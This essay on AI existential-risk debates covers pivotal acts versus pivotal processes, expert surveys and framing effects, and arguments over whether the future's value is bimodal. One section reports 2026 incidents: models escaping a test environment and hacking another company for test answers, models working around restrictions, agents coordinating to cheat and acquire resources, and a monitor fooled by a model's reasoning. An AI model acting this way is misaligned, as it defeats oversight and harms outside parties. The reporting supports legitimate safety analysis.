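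In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch (2022) agrees that no weak and safe system could do the job, and thinks this is why no single institution should attempt it. If a lab planned to destroy everybody's chips, its rivals would take fright and race to get there first. The lab would also need staff willing to violate other people's property and national borders, which might make its chief executive wonder what else they were willing to do.

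Critch prefers a pivotal process, in which several states and companies each carry out part of the change. For example, they might gradually make the internet much more secure and install devices to shut down hardware that seemed to be running rogue AI. In a comment, Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had chosen a scary example in order to be honest, and that Critch's plan sounded less scary only because it was vaguer.

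Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on this example, because a forceful measure is still forceful when ten governments carry it out together. But Critch's argument was mainly about who should act. Other countries are less likely to panic over a plan they helped design, even if it leads to the same controls.

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit would rather stop using the term "pivotal act". He thinks it divides a continuous range of actions into two and encourages people to come up with heroic plans. Engineers make nuclear power plants safe mostly through dull measures, intervening at many points and adding layers of defence so that one failure doesn't spread. Kulveit admits that a SWAT team could also have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting the reactor down. He also noticed that one binary distinction tends to lead to others. People who divide acts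 into pivotal and non-pivotal go on to divide AIs into strong and weak, and then research tools into those that work on strong AIs and those that don't.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, replied that people can't tell from a general rule about complex systems when they have met an exception, and that AGI is new enough to be one. Another commenter, who didn't insist on a single act, pointed out that many helpful-sounding plans wouldn't end the period of high risk even if people carried out all of them. This seems to me the part of the argument worth keeping.

 

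A planner can rely on many small measures, as Kulveit recommends, and still ask whether the total is enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares now look to governments to stop the race to superintelligence. An agreement among many states looks more like Critch's pivotal process than like one lab's pivotal act. Even so, the philosopher William MacAskill, in the thread *A reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, says the book comes closer than he does to relying on a single solution. He prefers to try everything at once. A halt would leave time for other measures, so the two approaches are compatible. They differ most if the halt fails, because Yudkowsky and Soares see little hope in the alternatives.

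### What the AI incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two experimental models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, to get the answers to their test. NPR's *OpenAI models hacked into another AI company by themselves* (2026) described this as the first verifiable case of an AI lab losing control of its own models. Anthropic then searched its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected.

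Everyone involved recovered, and observers disagree about what that shows. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that later failures will have far greater consequences. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #78*, likewise says the damage appears limited but the same abilities could do much more harm. OpenAI drew a more optimistic lesson from a separate set of failures. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal use of a model that kept working around its restrictions, built new tests and monitors based on what had gone wrong, and then restored access. OpenAI says the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

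Some of Anthropic's findings support this optimism about learning from weaker systems. In a replay of one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Researchers also learned something about what causes misbehavior. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a model deliberately trained on 80 tasks it could cheat at became willing to attack simulated outside systems. Anthropic's ordinary models misbehaved less in the same simulations.

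Other findings fit the stark view better. Anthropic's pre-release tests didn't reveal how serious the problem was, and one incident in January went unnoticed until August. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, and one type of monitor would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning. Anthropic is also unsure how much of the newer models' improvement will carry over to the real world, because those models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. Here the problem of Bob the mock dictator has already come up in practice, with much lower stakes.

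In the Anthropic incidents, though, each model worked alone, stuck to its assigned task and made no attempt to hide the evidence. This is recklessness, which is easier to spot than the patient deception that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. The OpenAI case may be worse. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of AI agents that coordinated over the summer to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. It also says that OpenAI was slow to disclose this and that its first announcements made it sound less serious than it was. If that's true, it is a problem for the optimists in particular, since people can't learn from failures they don't hear about.

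Anthropic also had to revise its first account. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, partly because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had decided that it shouldn't have taken their word and that the models' reasoning was biased. Barak had warned that people might explain failures away, and Anthropic started to do so before correcting itself within two months.

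Barak had also predicted that accidents would come well before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky and Soares expected AIs to misbehave, so the incidents are only weak evidence for one view over the other. They are a bigger problem for Barnett and colleagues, who wrote in 2025 that we rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone. These AIs weren't caught doing that either, but the point is less reassuring now that AIs have attacked real companies without anyone asking them to. We can't learn much about the first critical try from the companies' recovery, because both sides expect people to recover from failures when the AIs are still too weak to stop them.

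Anthropic's conclusion is somewhere between the two positions. It continues to study failures and improve its models, but it now also wants a verifiable way for the industry to slow down together, so that safety research has time to keep up. Outside the companies, the Associated Press's *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly consider it plausible that an AI could break away and pursue its own agenda.

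### Why the truth need not lie in the middle

If one expert predicts that AI will cause extinction and another predicts that it will be a normal technology, their disagreement is no reason to expect something moderately bad. Suppose one engineer says that the ice on a lake will hold a lorry and another says that it will break. A driver who trusts them equally should split the difference between their probabilities and think there is a 50% chance that the ice breaks, rather than expect the lorry to sink halfway.

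Yudkowsky made a related point in his 2008 essay "The Fallacy of Gray", which describes a person who notices that nothing is purely black or white and concludes that everything is the same shade of grey. He argued that this person has only replaced a two-colour view with a one-colour view. In the debate about AI, people commit this fallacy when they say only that every technology has risks, since cars and nuclear weapons both have risks and we treat them differently.

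The essay is just as useful to the critics. Millidge and Karnofsky compare safety measures rather than claiming that all are equally good, and they think the differences between shades of grey are what matters. The fallacy also doesn't show that any particular question is black and white. To show that the question of superintelligence is, Yudkowsky and Soares still need their specific arguments. According to Lawfare's review of their book, these depend on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. A reader who gives the pessimistic answer to each a 70% chance, independently of the others, should put the chance of catastrophe at about 34%, which is still a serious risk but far from the certainty of the book's title.

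## Do people really think in twos? Experiments and expert surveys

Critics of all-or-nothing thinking say that people reduce a wide range of possible futures to two. Psychologists have found that people do something similar with ordinary evidence. But when a survey offers AI researchers more than two outcomes, most of them use the extra ones.

### Binary bias

In *The Binary Bias*, Fisher and Keil (2018) found that people summing up graded data tend to sort it into two bins, such as "for" and "against", and then judge by the difference between the bins. People notice which side of the middle a piece of evidence falls on, but give too little weight to how far from the middle it is.

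For example, imagine ten studies of a food supplement. Six find that it adds a month to people's lives, and four find that it shortens them by five months. The average effect is a loss of 1.4 months, so the supplement looks harmful. Someone who only counts the studies sees that most found a benefit and concludes that it probably helps.

The Association for Psychological Science's press release *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information* describes six studies with 1,851 participants in total. Participants combined conflicting scientific reports, read several kinds of graph, and used data to make decisions about health, money and public policy. The binary bias appeared across these tasks, and Fisher and Keil say other statistical features of the data can't explain it. They suspect it is a mental shortcut for getting through a lot of information quickly, according to a copy of the release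 on Therapy Toronto.

So people probably lose detail when they summarise evidence, and someone who reads six mildly reassuring reports about AI and four alarming ones might end up too reassured. But this is weak support for the two-outcome claim. Fisher and Keil's participants had the data in front of them, but nobody has data on how superintelligence will turn out. A person could also count evidence in this crude way and still believe that many outcomes are possible.

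### Single-action bias

The psychologist Elke Weber described a "single-action bias", in which people who have taken one step against a danger feel less need to take others. This could help explain the single-solution view. After a government passes one AI law, for instance, its members may worry less and lose interest in further measures.

The evidence that taking one precaution leads people to neglect others is much thinner. *Single-Action Bias*, an entry in an online collection of concepts, says that people who buy bottled water before a hurricane often neglect to board up their windows or plan an evacuation. The entry calls the bias well documented, but this example doesn't show that buying the water caused the neglect, because a household that buys only water may be short of money or time. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to randomly assign some people to take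 a first step, then compare what they do next with what the others do. There seems to be no large, preregistered replication of that kind.

Even if the bias is real, it concerns motivation more than belief. An official could know that AI safety needs ten measures and still lose the motivation to continue after the first.

### Five outcomes instead of two

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. About 15% of those contacted replied. For one question, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, published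 the 2,704 answers on its page *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| Long-run effect of HLMI on humanity | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (such as people flourishing much more) | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad (such as extinction) | 9% | 5% |

On average, researchers put 32% probability on the two extremes and 68% on the three outcomes between them. But these averages don't show whether individual researchers were uncertain. The means could be much the same if a third of the researchers were sure of one extreme or the other and the rest were sure of a moderate outcome.

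Individual answers show that many AI researchers, optimists and pessimists alike, think both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes are possible. Grace and colleagues found that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

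This tells us less about whether they believe in only two outcomes, because the 64% also includes anyone who expects either ruin or triumph at even odds. Someone who believes in only two outcomes would put nearly all their probability on the extremes. The means limit how many respondents can have done this. If each member of a group put at least 90% on the extremes, and the average for all respondents is 32%, the group can be at most 32/90 of the total, or about 36%. It could be that large only if everyone else gave the extremes no probability, so the real share is probably much smaller. AI Impacts has released the anonymised answers, so anyone could count the exact share.

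A bigger problem is that each of the survey's labels can cover very different futures. Its example of an extremely bad outcome was human extinction, but its example of an extremely good one was rapid growth in human flourishing, which falls well short of utopia. "On balance good" could include a comfortable world that AI runs permanently. So a researcher could spread probability over all five outcomes and still agree with a longtermist who counts that world as a catastrophe and sorts nearly all futures into two categories.

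Other waves of the survey had similar results. According to the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the average probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the average for the two extremes combined also fell slightly. The median for extremely good outcomes had already fallen from 20% in 2016 to 10%. Katja Grace led another wave in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

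Some researchers do give one-sided answers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers a similar survey from 2019, in which 11% of respondents put all of their probability on the two good outcomes. These respondents may well be overconfident, but they weren't seeing only ruin and triumph, because they gave ruin no chance at all.

### People closer to the debate

Most of the researchers in these surveys don't work on AI safety, but critics usually have people in the safety debate in mind. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) surveyed a group closer to that debate. In August 2020 they contacted 135 researchers, mostly at leading AI safety and governance organisations, to find out which routes to an existential catastrophe they found most likely, and 75 replied.

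A survey like this divides up only the bad outcomes, so a safety researcher could give careful probabilities to several of them and still believe that the only alternative is triumph. In the LessWrong discussion of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, one of the survey's makers also acknowledged that the scenarios weren't cleanly separate and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". One question combined catastrophes from using AI too much with catastrophes from using it too little.

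Survey results also depend heavily on who answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* points out that in earlier expert surveys, people who thought the subject was silly might not have replied. A survey of safety researchers has the opposite problem, since people who aren't worried about AI seldom choose that career. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters who resembled junior AI professionals with views common in the safety community. Three-quarters of them gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, while only 38% of AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

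Grace and colleagues compared respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines with those who had thought little. The comparison could help show whether people think more in extremes once they have thought hard about the subject, but the preprint contradicts itself. In one table, 71% of the people who had thought a lot give extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. In another, the median for what seems to be the same group is 5%, but it would have to be above 10% if the first figure were right.

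The best evidence that experts split into two groups comes from Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field found that many experts highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with these ideas were the least worried. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises the results as two polarised camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool and has a low p(doom), and the other sees it as an uncontrollable agent and has a high one.

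Field's finding on familiarity could mean that safety arguments persuade the people who study them, or that worried people choose to study them. Either way, the two camps disagree mainly about what kind of thing AI is, and a member of either camp could still expect any of many different outcomes.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The most detailed recent answers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), there had been little systematic work on the full range of views about AI. The institute surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records at prediction) every month.

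In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how much AI will have changed society by 2040. It used the statistician Nate Silver's scale of technologies, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts on average gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which leaves 30% for anything smaller. Among experts who had also answered the previous summer, the average level rose only from 7.86 to 8.06.

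Most stark claims describe outcomes near the top of this scale. The experts take that possibility seriously, but they give most of their probability to lower levels. The scale measures only the size of the change, so an AI at level 10 could be a triumph, a disaster or a mixture.

A later round, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), covered harms of different sizes. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years at 5% if AI progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow. The median expert also gave roughly a one in four chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid.

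The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that panellists think rapid progress could raise life expectancy by ten years. Several of these forecasts could easily come true together. A world where people live longer and are richer but no happier, and where there are more dictatorships, would be hard to call either a disaster or a triumph.

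### How the questions shape the answers

Surveys can also create some of the spread they measure. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, showed that people's probabilities lean towards an even split over whatever events the questioner lists, an effect called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen suspect that people typically start from an "ignorance prior", which gives every listed event the same probability, and then adjust it too little for what they know.

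For example, if a researcher asks whether Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week, people tend to think of two possibilities and start their estimate near 1/2. If the researcher asks which day will be the hottest, they start near 1/7. The event is the same, but people give Sunday a lower probability in the second version.

The effect has held up fairly well. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four experiments that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003. Their sample of 603 American participants was large enough to detect the effect reliably, according to Peer Community In, a service that organises reviews of research. Ding and Feldman report support for partition dependence, though it varied more with context than they had expected.

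A simple formula shows what this could do to a survey about AI. If a question has n possible answers, the reported probability might be

w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × p,

where p is what the person would say without any list and w is the pull of the even split. Take a researcher who privately gives extinction 2%, with w at an invented value of 0.2. Asked a yes-or-no question, this researcher would report 11.6%. With five outcomes to choose from, the same researcher would report 5.6%.

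The 2023 survey shows some signs of this. An even split over five outcomes would give each 20%, and three of the five means are within three points of that. Respondents might have started from the even split and moved some probability away from extinction and towards "on balance good". But they would also have given these answers if these were their actual estimates.

A separate question in the same survey gives a better clue. Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 randomly chosen respondents how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The mean answer was 16.2%, compared with 9% for all extremely bad outcomes in the five-way question. One would expect the five-way figure to be higher, since that question already assumed that HLMI will exist and seems to cover at least as much. Partition dependence predicts a gap in this direction, because answers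 shift towards 50% when a question has two options and towards 20% when it has five. The median was 5% both times, though, so the gap comes from the people who gave higher numbers. Some of them may also think that humanity could lose power without the outcome being extremely bad.

Other changes in wording can have much larger effects. Grace and colleagues mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when people first saw the odds of some other unlikely events. In the 2023 survey itself, AI researchers as a group expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review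 of the field, also warns about such framing effects.

At a public event at Harvard, the median audience member chose the 40–60% range for the probability of AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment. In 2023, AI researchers' median answer to a very similar question was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists several possible reasons for the gap, including a self-selected audience, two more years of AI progress, and the answer format, since the audience chose from ranges while the researchers wrote their own numbers. Nobody can say how much of the gap is due to the format.

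Expertise may reduce partition dependence. *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) found a weaker effect among people with more relevant experience. But its studies involved dividing up money and choosing between options, which people can practice, whereas nobody has practice with the long-run effects of superintelligence.

Someone who is certain about how AI will progress can still give a mixed answer. LEAP's panellists predicted what share of the panel would eventually describe AI progress up to 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. The average prediction for "rapid" was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute at first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panellist who was sure that progress would be on the border between moderate and rapid might expect the panel to be divided, and would split their prediction accordingly.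 The institute corrected its wording after readers objected, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*.

Still, partition dependence can't explain all of the spread. People can resist the pull toward an even split, and in 2019, 11% did so by putting nothing on neutral or bad outcomes.

### Beliefs, talk or questions

Questions can also make people's views look more binary than they are. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes a 2022 survey of computational linguists in which 36% agreed and 64% disagreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Two linguists who both put the chance at 10% could easily have answered differently, if only one of them considered 10% plausible. A question about p(doom) has a similar effect when it groups all other outcomes together without naming them.

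No study seems to have tested AI safety researchers directly for binary thinking, though it wouldn't be hard to do. An experimenter could ask a random group of them to write down the possible outcomes of advanced AI in their own words, and give the others a list of two or five outcomes. If the first group mostly came up with two, the bias would be in their beliefs. The experimenter could also show the researchers mixed evidence about a safety method, as Fisher and Keil did with other subjects, and see whether they weigh the results or just count them.

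Until somebody runs a test like this, the evidence suggests that the all-or-nothing pattern among AI researchers in general comes more from how they talk and the questions they are asked than from what they believe. Hinton's estimate of the risk, for example, leaves plenty of room for outcomes that his conference remark about motherly AI ruled out. The question is still open for AI safety researchers, whom critics most often accuse of thinking this way.

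## Is the value of the future either very high or close to zero?

People could be right to sort the future into two categories. The AI researchers in the surveys spread their probability over several outcomes, but nobody asked them how much better each outcome was than the next. If even a pleasant future is worth almost nothing compared with the best one, two categories may be enough for someone who wants to do as much good as possible.

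Longtermists have argued about this mainly because it affects what they should work on. If the value of the future will be either very high or close to zero, longtermists should put all their effort into preventing existential catastrophe. If not, they could also do a lot of good by improving the futures in which no catastrophe happens.

### Maxipok

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He argued that the future could contain so many good lives that even a small cut in the chance of losing them would outweigh nearly any ordinary benefit. He had earlier written that, for one kind of utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

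Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, replied that the size of the future is a reason to care about anything that affects it permanently, not only about preventing catastrophes. He calls any lasting shift in how the world develops a "trajectory change". The US Constitution caused one, because its framers could easily have written a different document and Americans now find it hard to change. Making the future a millionth better would do less good than preventing extinction, but it might still deserve more work if it is much easier or if nobody else is working on it.

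Bostrom answered in an e-mail, which Beckstead published with the post. He wrote that the idea of existential risk is more useful if likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. If a wide range of plausible futures differed only by degrees, people would need a more complicated calculation. He gave two reasons to expect a sharp division: extinction is all-or-nothing, and many good-enough civilisations might gradually approach the best possible course. But he accepted that some things, such as global values and coordination, might vary more or less continuously and affect the long-term outcome by degrees.

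### Existential impact and trajectory impact

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, separate the two ways of improving the future with a formula. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it. If a catastrophic future is worth zero, the expected value of the future is P × K. Now compare an action x with a baseline b, in which someone simply wastes the time or money. The action changes expected value by

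Px·Kx − Pb·Kb.

Subtracting Px·Kb and adding it back leaves the total the same, but splits it into two parts:

change in expected value = (Px − Pb)·Kb + Px·(Kx − Kb).

MacAskill and Assadi call (Px − Pb)·Kb the action's existential impact, because it comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. They call Px·(Kx − Kb) its trajectory impact, because it comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe. Someone who follows Maxipok considers only P, not any change in K.

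Following Maxipok can lead to bad choices. Suppose advanced bioweapons give small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would cut that risk to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If K is the value of the future without that government, given survival, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99)·K = 0.01K, and the trajectory impact is 1·(0.95K − K) = −0.05K. The total is −0.04K, so the world government makes things worse, but someone following Maxipok would still choose it.

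If the original risk were r, having the government would add rK in value and subtract 0.05K, so it would be worth having only if r were above 5%. Following maxipok would mean choosing the government whether r were 10% or 1%, which would be a mistake at 1%.

A defender could object that an authoritarian world government might become permanently totalitarian, which would be an existential catastrophe. Someone following Maxipok might then oppose the government after all. But this changes the example, which stipulates that the loss is only 5%. The example shows that the rule can fail, but not how often real choices resemble it.

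### What Dichotomy claims

Justifying Maxipok requires a reason to think that trajectory impact is always small. The most common reason is what MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, the claim that the difference our civilisation makes to the value of the universe is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take". If Dichotomy is true, a graph of possible futures by value would have two peaks, one at or near zero and another at some high value, with little probability in between. Nothing we did could move futures out of those two clusters.

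MacAskill and Assadi also state Maxipok more exactly. In the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best on existential impact. For example, an action with 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might need at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. Maxipok follows from Dichotomy if people can meaningfully change the probability of catastrophe and the differences within each cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the clusters.

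For this to work, the clusters must be so narrow that the differences within them are small even compared with the changes in risk that people can actually bring about. In the world-government case, the difference between futures worth K and 0.95K outweighs a one-point cut in the risk of extinction, though both futures might appear to belong to the same high peak on a graph.

### Would good societies converge on the best one?

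Bostrom suggested that a civilisation might only need to be good enough. If any society that can achieve 1% of the possible value will probably go on to achieve 90%, few futures will end up in between. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. On this view, a society past some ethical threshold would keep noticing and correcting its mistakes until it was close to ideal.

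An argument from economics makes this more plausible. Suppose people care about both themselves and doing good, so their utility is U = f(x) + g(y), where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on moral causes. The function f flattens out, since a tenth house adds less utility than the first, while g rises at a roughly constant rate.

For example, suppose that spending x on yourself is worth f(x) = 1,000 ln x to you, and spending y on doing good is worth g(y) = y. One more unit spent on yourself adds about 1,000/x, while one more unit spent on doing good always adds 1, so you would spend the first 1,000 on yourself and give away the rest. With a budget of 2,000 you would give away half, and with a budget of a million you would give away 99.9%. If future people are extremely rich, even those with a weak wish to do good would spend nearly everything on it.

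MacAskill and Assadi doubt that the money would go to the right things. Some selfish desires don't weaken as people get richer, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies the way people collect stamps. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, their competition can absorb any amount of wealth. Those who do spend on moral causes may also be wrong about morality and, for example, build endless temples to their god.

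Not everyone would have to listen to moral arguments, either. An immortal dictator could find out what is good and not care, or refuse to hear the arguments for fear of being persuaded. With no rivals, the dictator would also face no competitive pressure to change.

At best, then, the economic argument shows that future people will spend heavily on causes. Possible futures would cluster near the best one only if people also chose the same causes and were right about them. People who want to do whatever turns out to be right might come to agree by comparing evidence and arguments, but those who want to spread a particular religion or glorify a particular nation have no such reason to agree.

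### Does value have an upper limit?

If there is a fairly low limit to how good things can get, most futures in which we survive might come close to it. MacAskill and Assadi write this kind of view as V = f(total wellbeing), where f always rises but never passes some maximum. One such function is tanh, which never reaches 1. It gives 0.995 at 3 units of wellbeing and almost exactly 1 at 3 million units, so a future with a million times as much wellbeing would be only about half a percent better.

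An upper limit on value matches many people's intuitions. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy and free lives without war or environmental destruction. Hardly anyone would give that up for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. An upper limit also avoids the problem of fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward outweighs everything else.

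But the limit would have to fall within a fairly small range, low enough that most futures come near it but high enough that today's world isn't near it yet. If today's world already had 3 units on the tanh scale, there would be almost nothing left to gain, and the usual longtermist reason for preventing extinction would disappear.

Another difficulty with an upper limit on value is that it makes the value of what we do depend on how much wellbeing exists elsewhere. To decide what to do today, we might need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were, or how many alien civilisations there are. If the rest of the universe contains a huge amount of wellbeing, we can change the total only slightly, and within that small range each extra unit of wellbeing adds almost the same value. Someone who believed in an upper limit would then make much the same choices as someone who didn't, though they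 would care more about losses than gains.

Bad futures are the biggest problem for the view that the future's value is either very high or close to zero. If a solar system were full of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering, making it ten times as large would seem to make it about ten times as bad, and one could always make it worse by enlarging it again. If goodness has a limit and badness doesn't, a future's value can be far below zero, and making a bad future less bad could be very valuable.

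There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach, so if common-sense utopia is already close to the upper limit on value, then on this view the worst possible future is more than 10²² times as far below zero as the best is above it. A probability of that future greater than 1 in 10²² would make the expected value of survival negative. This view therefore gives little support to Maxipok, which assumes that survival is worth having.

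### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

A third argument for Dichotomy starts from whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources, which MacAskill and Assadi call "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, for instance, valorium might be the kind of computer that generates the most pleasure per joule. If valorium is vastly better than everything else, a civilisation that produces it has an enormously good future, and any other civilisation's future is worth close to nothing in comparison. This argument doesn't depend on convergence or an upper limit.

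An advanced civilisation that aims at something other than the good is unlikely to produce much good by accident. This is probably the best argument for Dichotomy, because it applies even to futures most people would call wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares reason similarly when they expect a future to lose nearly all its value if one essential ingredient is missing.

To test the idea, MacAskill and Assadi define it more precisely. They consider the ways future people are likely to use resources, leaving out harmful uses and those that produce value at close to maximum efficiency. On the "extremity of the best" view, the average efficiency of the remaining uses is less than a thousandth of the average for the near-maximum ones.

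Evidence from human experience is mixed on whether some experiences are enormously better than others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Dostoevsky described a similar bliss before his epileptic seizures. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. However, the senses tend to register light, sound and weight on a roughly logarithmic scale, so each doubling of the stimulus adds about the same amount to the sensation. Pleasure may work similarly, which is evidence against enormous differences, although some kinds of experience could still be far better than others.

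MacAskill and Assadi also suggest comparing ten years as good as the best moments of your life with three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years of nothing good or bad. If the best possible experience were more than about 1,200 times as good as those moments, the three days would be the better choice. Most people would probably prefer the ten years, or at least be unsure, but they may be unable to imagine the alternative. There was also no evolutionary pressure for human joy to be as intense as it could be. A predator can end an animal's chances of reproducing within minutes, and nothing can improve those chances as much as quickly, which may be why severe pain is easier to cause than rapture. Other kinds of mind might be able to feel more intense joy.

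The extreme view should be judged by what future people are likely to make on purpose. Even if almost every way of arranging matter is worthless, that is a bad argument for the view, since almost every arrangement also fails to make a car and General Motors still makes cars. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about whether the extreme view is true. A survey in which the best experience is often twice as intense as the next best certainly doesn't support a factor anywhere near a thousand.

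### Sharing the future

Even if valorium exists, different groups might control different parts of space. If the groups that make it hold 30% of the resources and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30% of the maximum. Bargaining or settlement could instead have given those groups 5% or 80%, so the value of the future could fall anywhere between the two peaks. Individuals can also divide their resources, spending some on themselves and some on what they think is right.

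If there were a million groups, each with an independent 30% chance of choosing valorium, nearly every future in which humanity survived would be worth close to 30% of the maximum. The graph would again have two peaks, one at zero and one at 30%. But if somebody raised each group's chance from 30% to 33%, the upper peak would move to 33% and those futures would become a tenth more valuable. Under Dichotomy, that kind of improvement is impossible, because no action can move futures outside the clusters.

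Sharing resources is less of a problem for Dichotomy if value has a low upper limit, because a modest share might be enough to reach that limit. This holds only if the other groups do no serious harm. If some of them fill their territory with suffering, the total value could still be almost anything.

### Why uncertainty does not settle the question

The other general argument against Dichotomy is that we don't know which of these theories is true. If you combine a forecast that has two peaks with one that is spread out, the result has some probability in the middle. MacAskill and Assadi think this simple form of the argument is "too quick", because the stakes might be much higher on one theory than on the other.

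Suppose you think two theories are equally likely. According to the first, the future will be worth either 0 or 1,000 units. According to the second, it could be worth anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. When you average the two forecasts, the result still has two peaks, because any value between 0 and 1 is practically zero on a scale that goes up to 1,000. So uncertainty about which theory is right doesn't blur the peaks if the best futures on the two-peak theory are vastly better than the best futures on its rivals.

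MacAskill and Assadi look for reasons to think the stakes are higher if Dichotomy is true. Things might matter much more if there are objective moral truths, but those truths wouldn't guarantee that societies converge, because a society could know them and still ignore them. An upper limit on value doesn't provide a reason either. Comparing theories that measure value differently requires a common scale, which one could set, for example, by treating the best possible future as equally good on all of them. MacAskill and Assadi try five ways of setting the scale, and none makes the best futures better on a theory with a reasonably low upper limit.

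The extreme view about valorium does better. One way to set the scale is to assume that some small harm, such as a stubbed toe, is equally bad on every theory. The best futures are then much better if the extreme view is true, so that view might dominate the calculation even if it is unlikely.

But even more extreme views would then dominate. If you give a 10% chance to the view that valorium is 1,000 times as good as ordinary things, and a 1% chance to the view that it is 100,000 times as good, these add 100 and 1,000 to its expected value. A view on which it is ten billion times as good would outweigh both unless you gave it a chance below about one in ten million, and there is always a more extreme view. The expected value could grow without limit, as in the St Petersburg game, a coin-tossing game in which the prize keeps doubling and the expected winnings are infinite.

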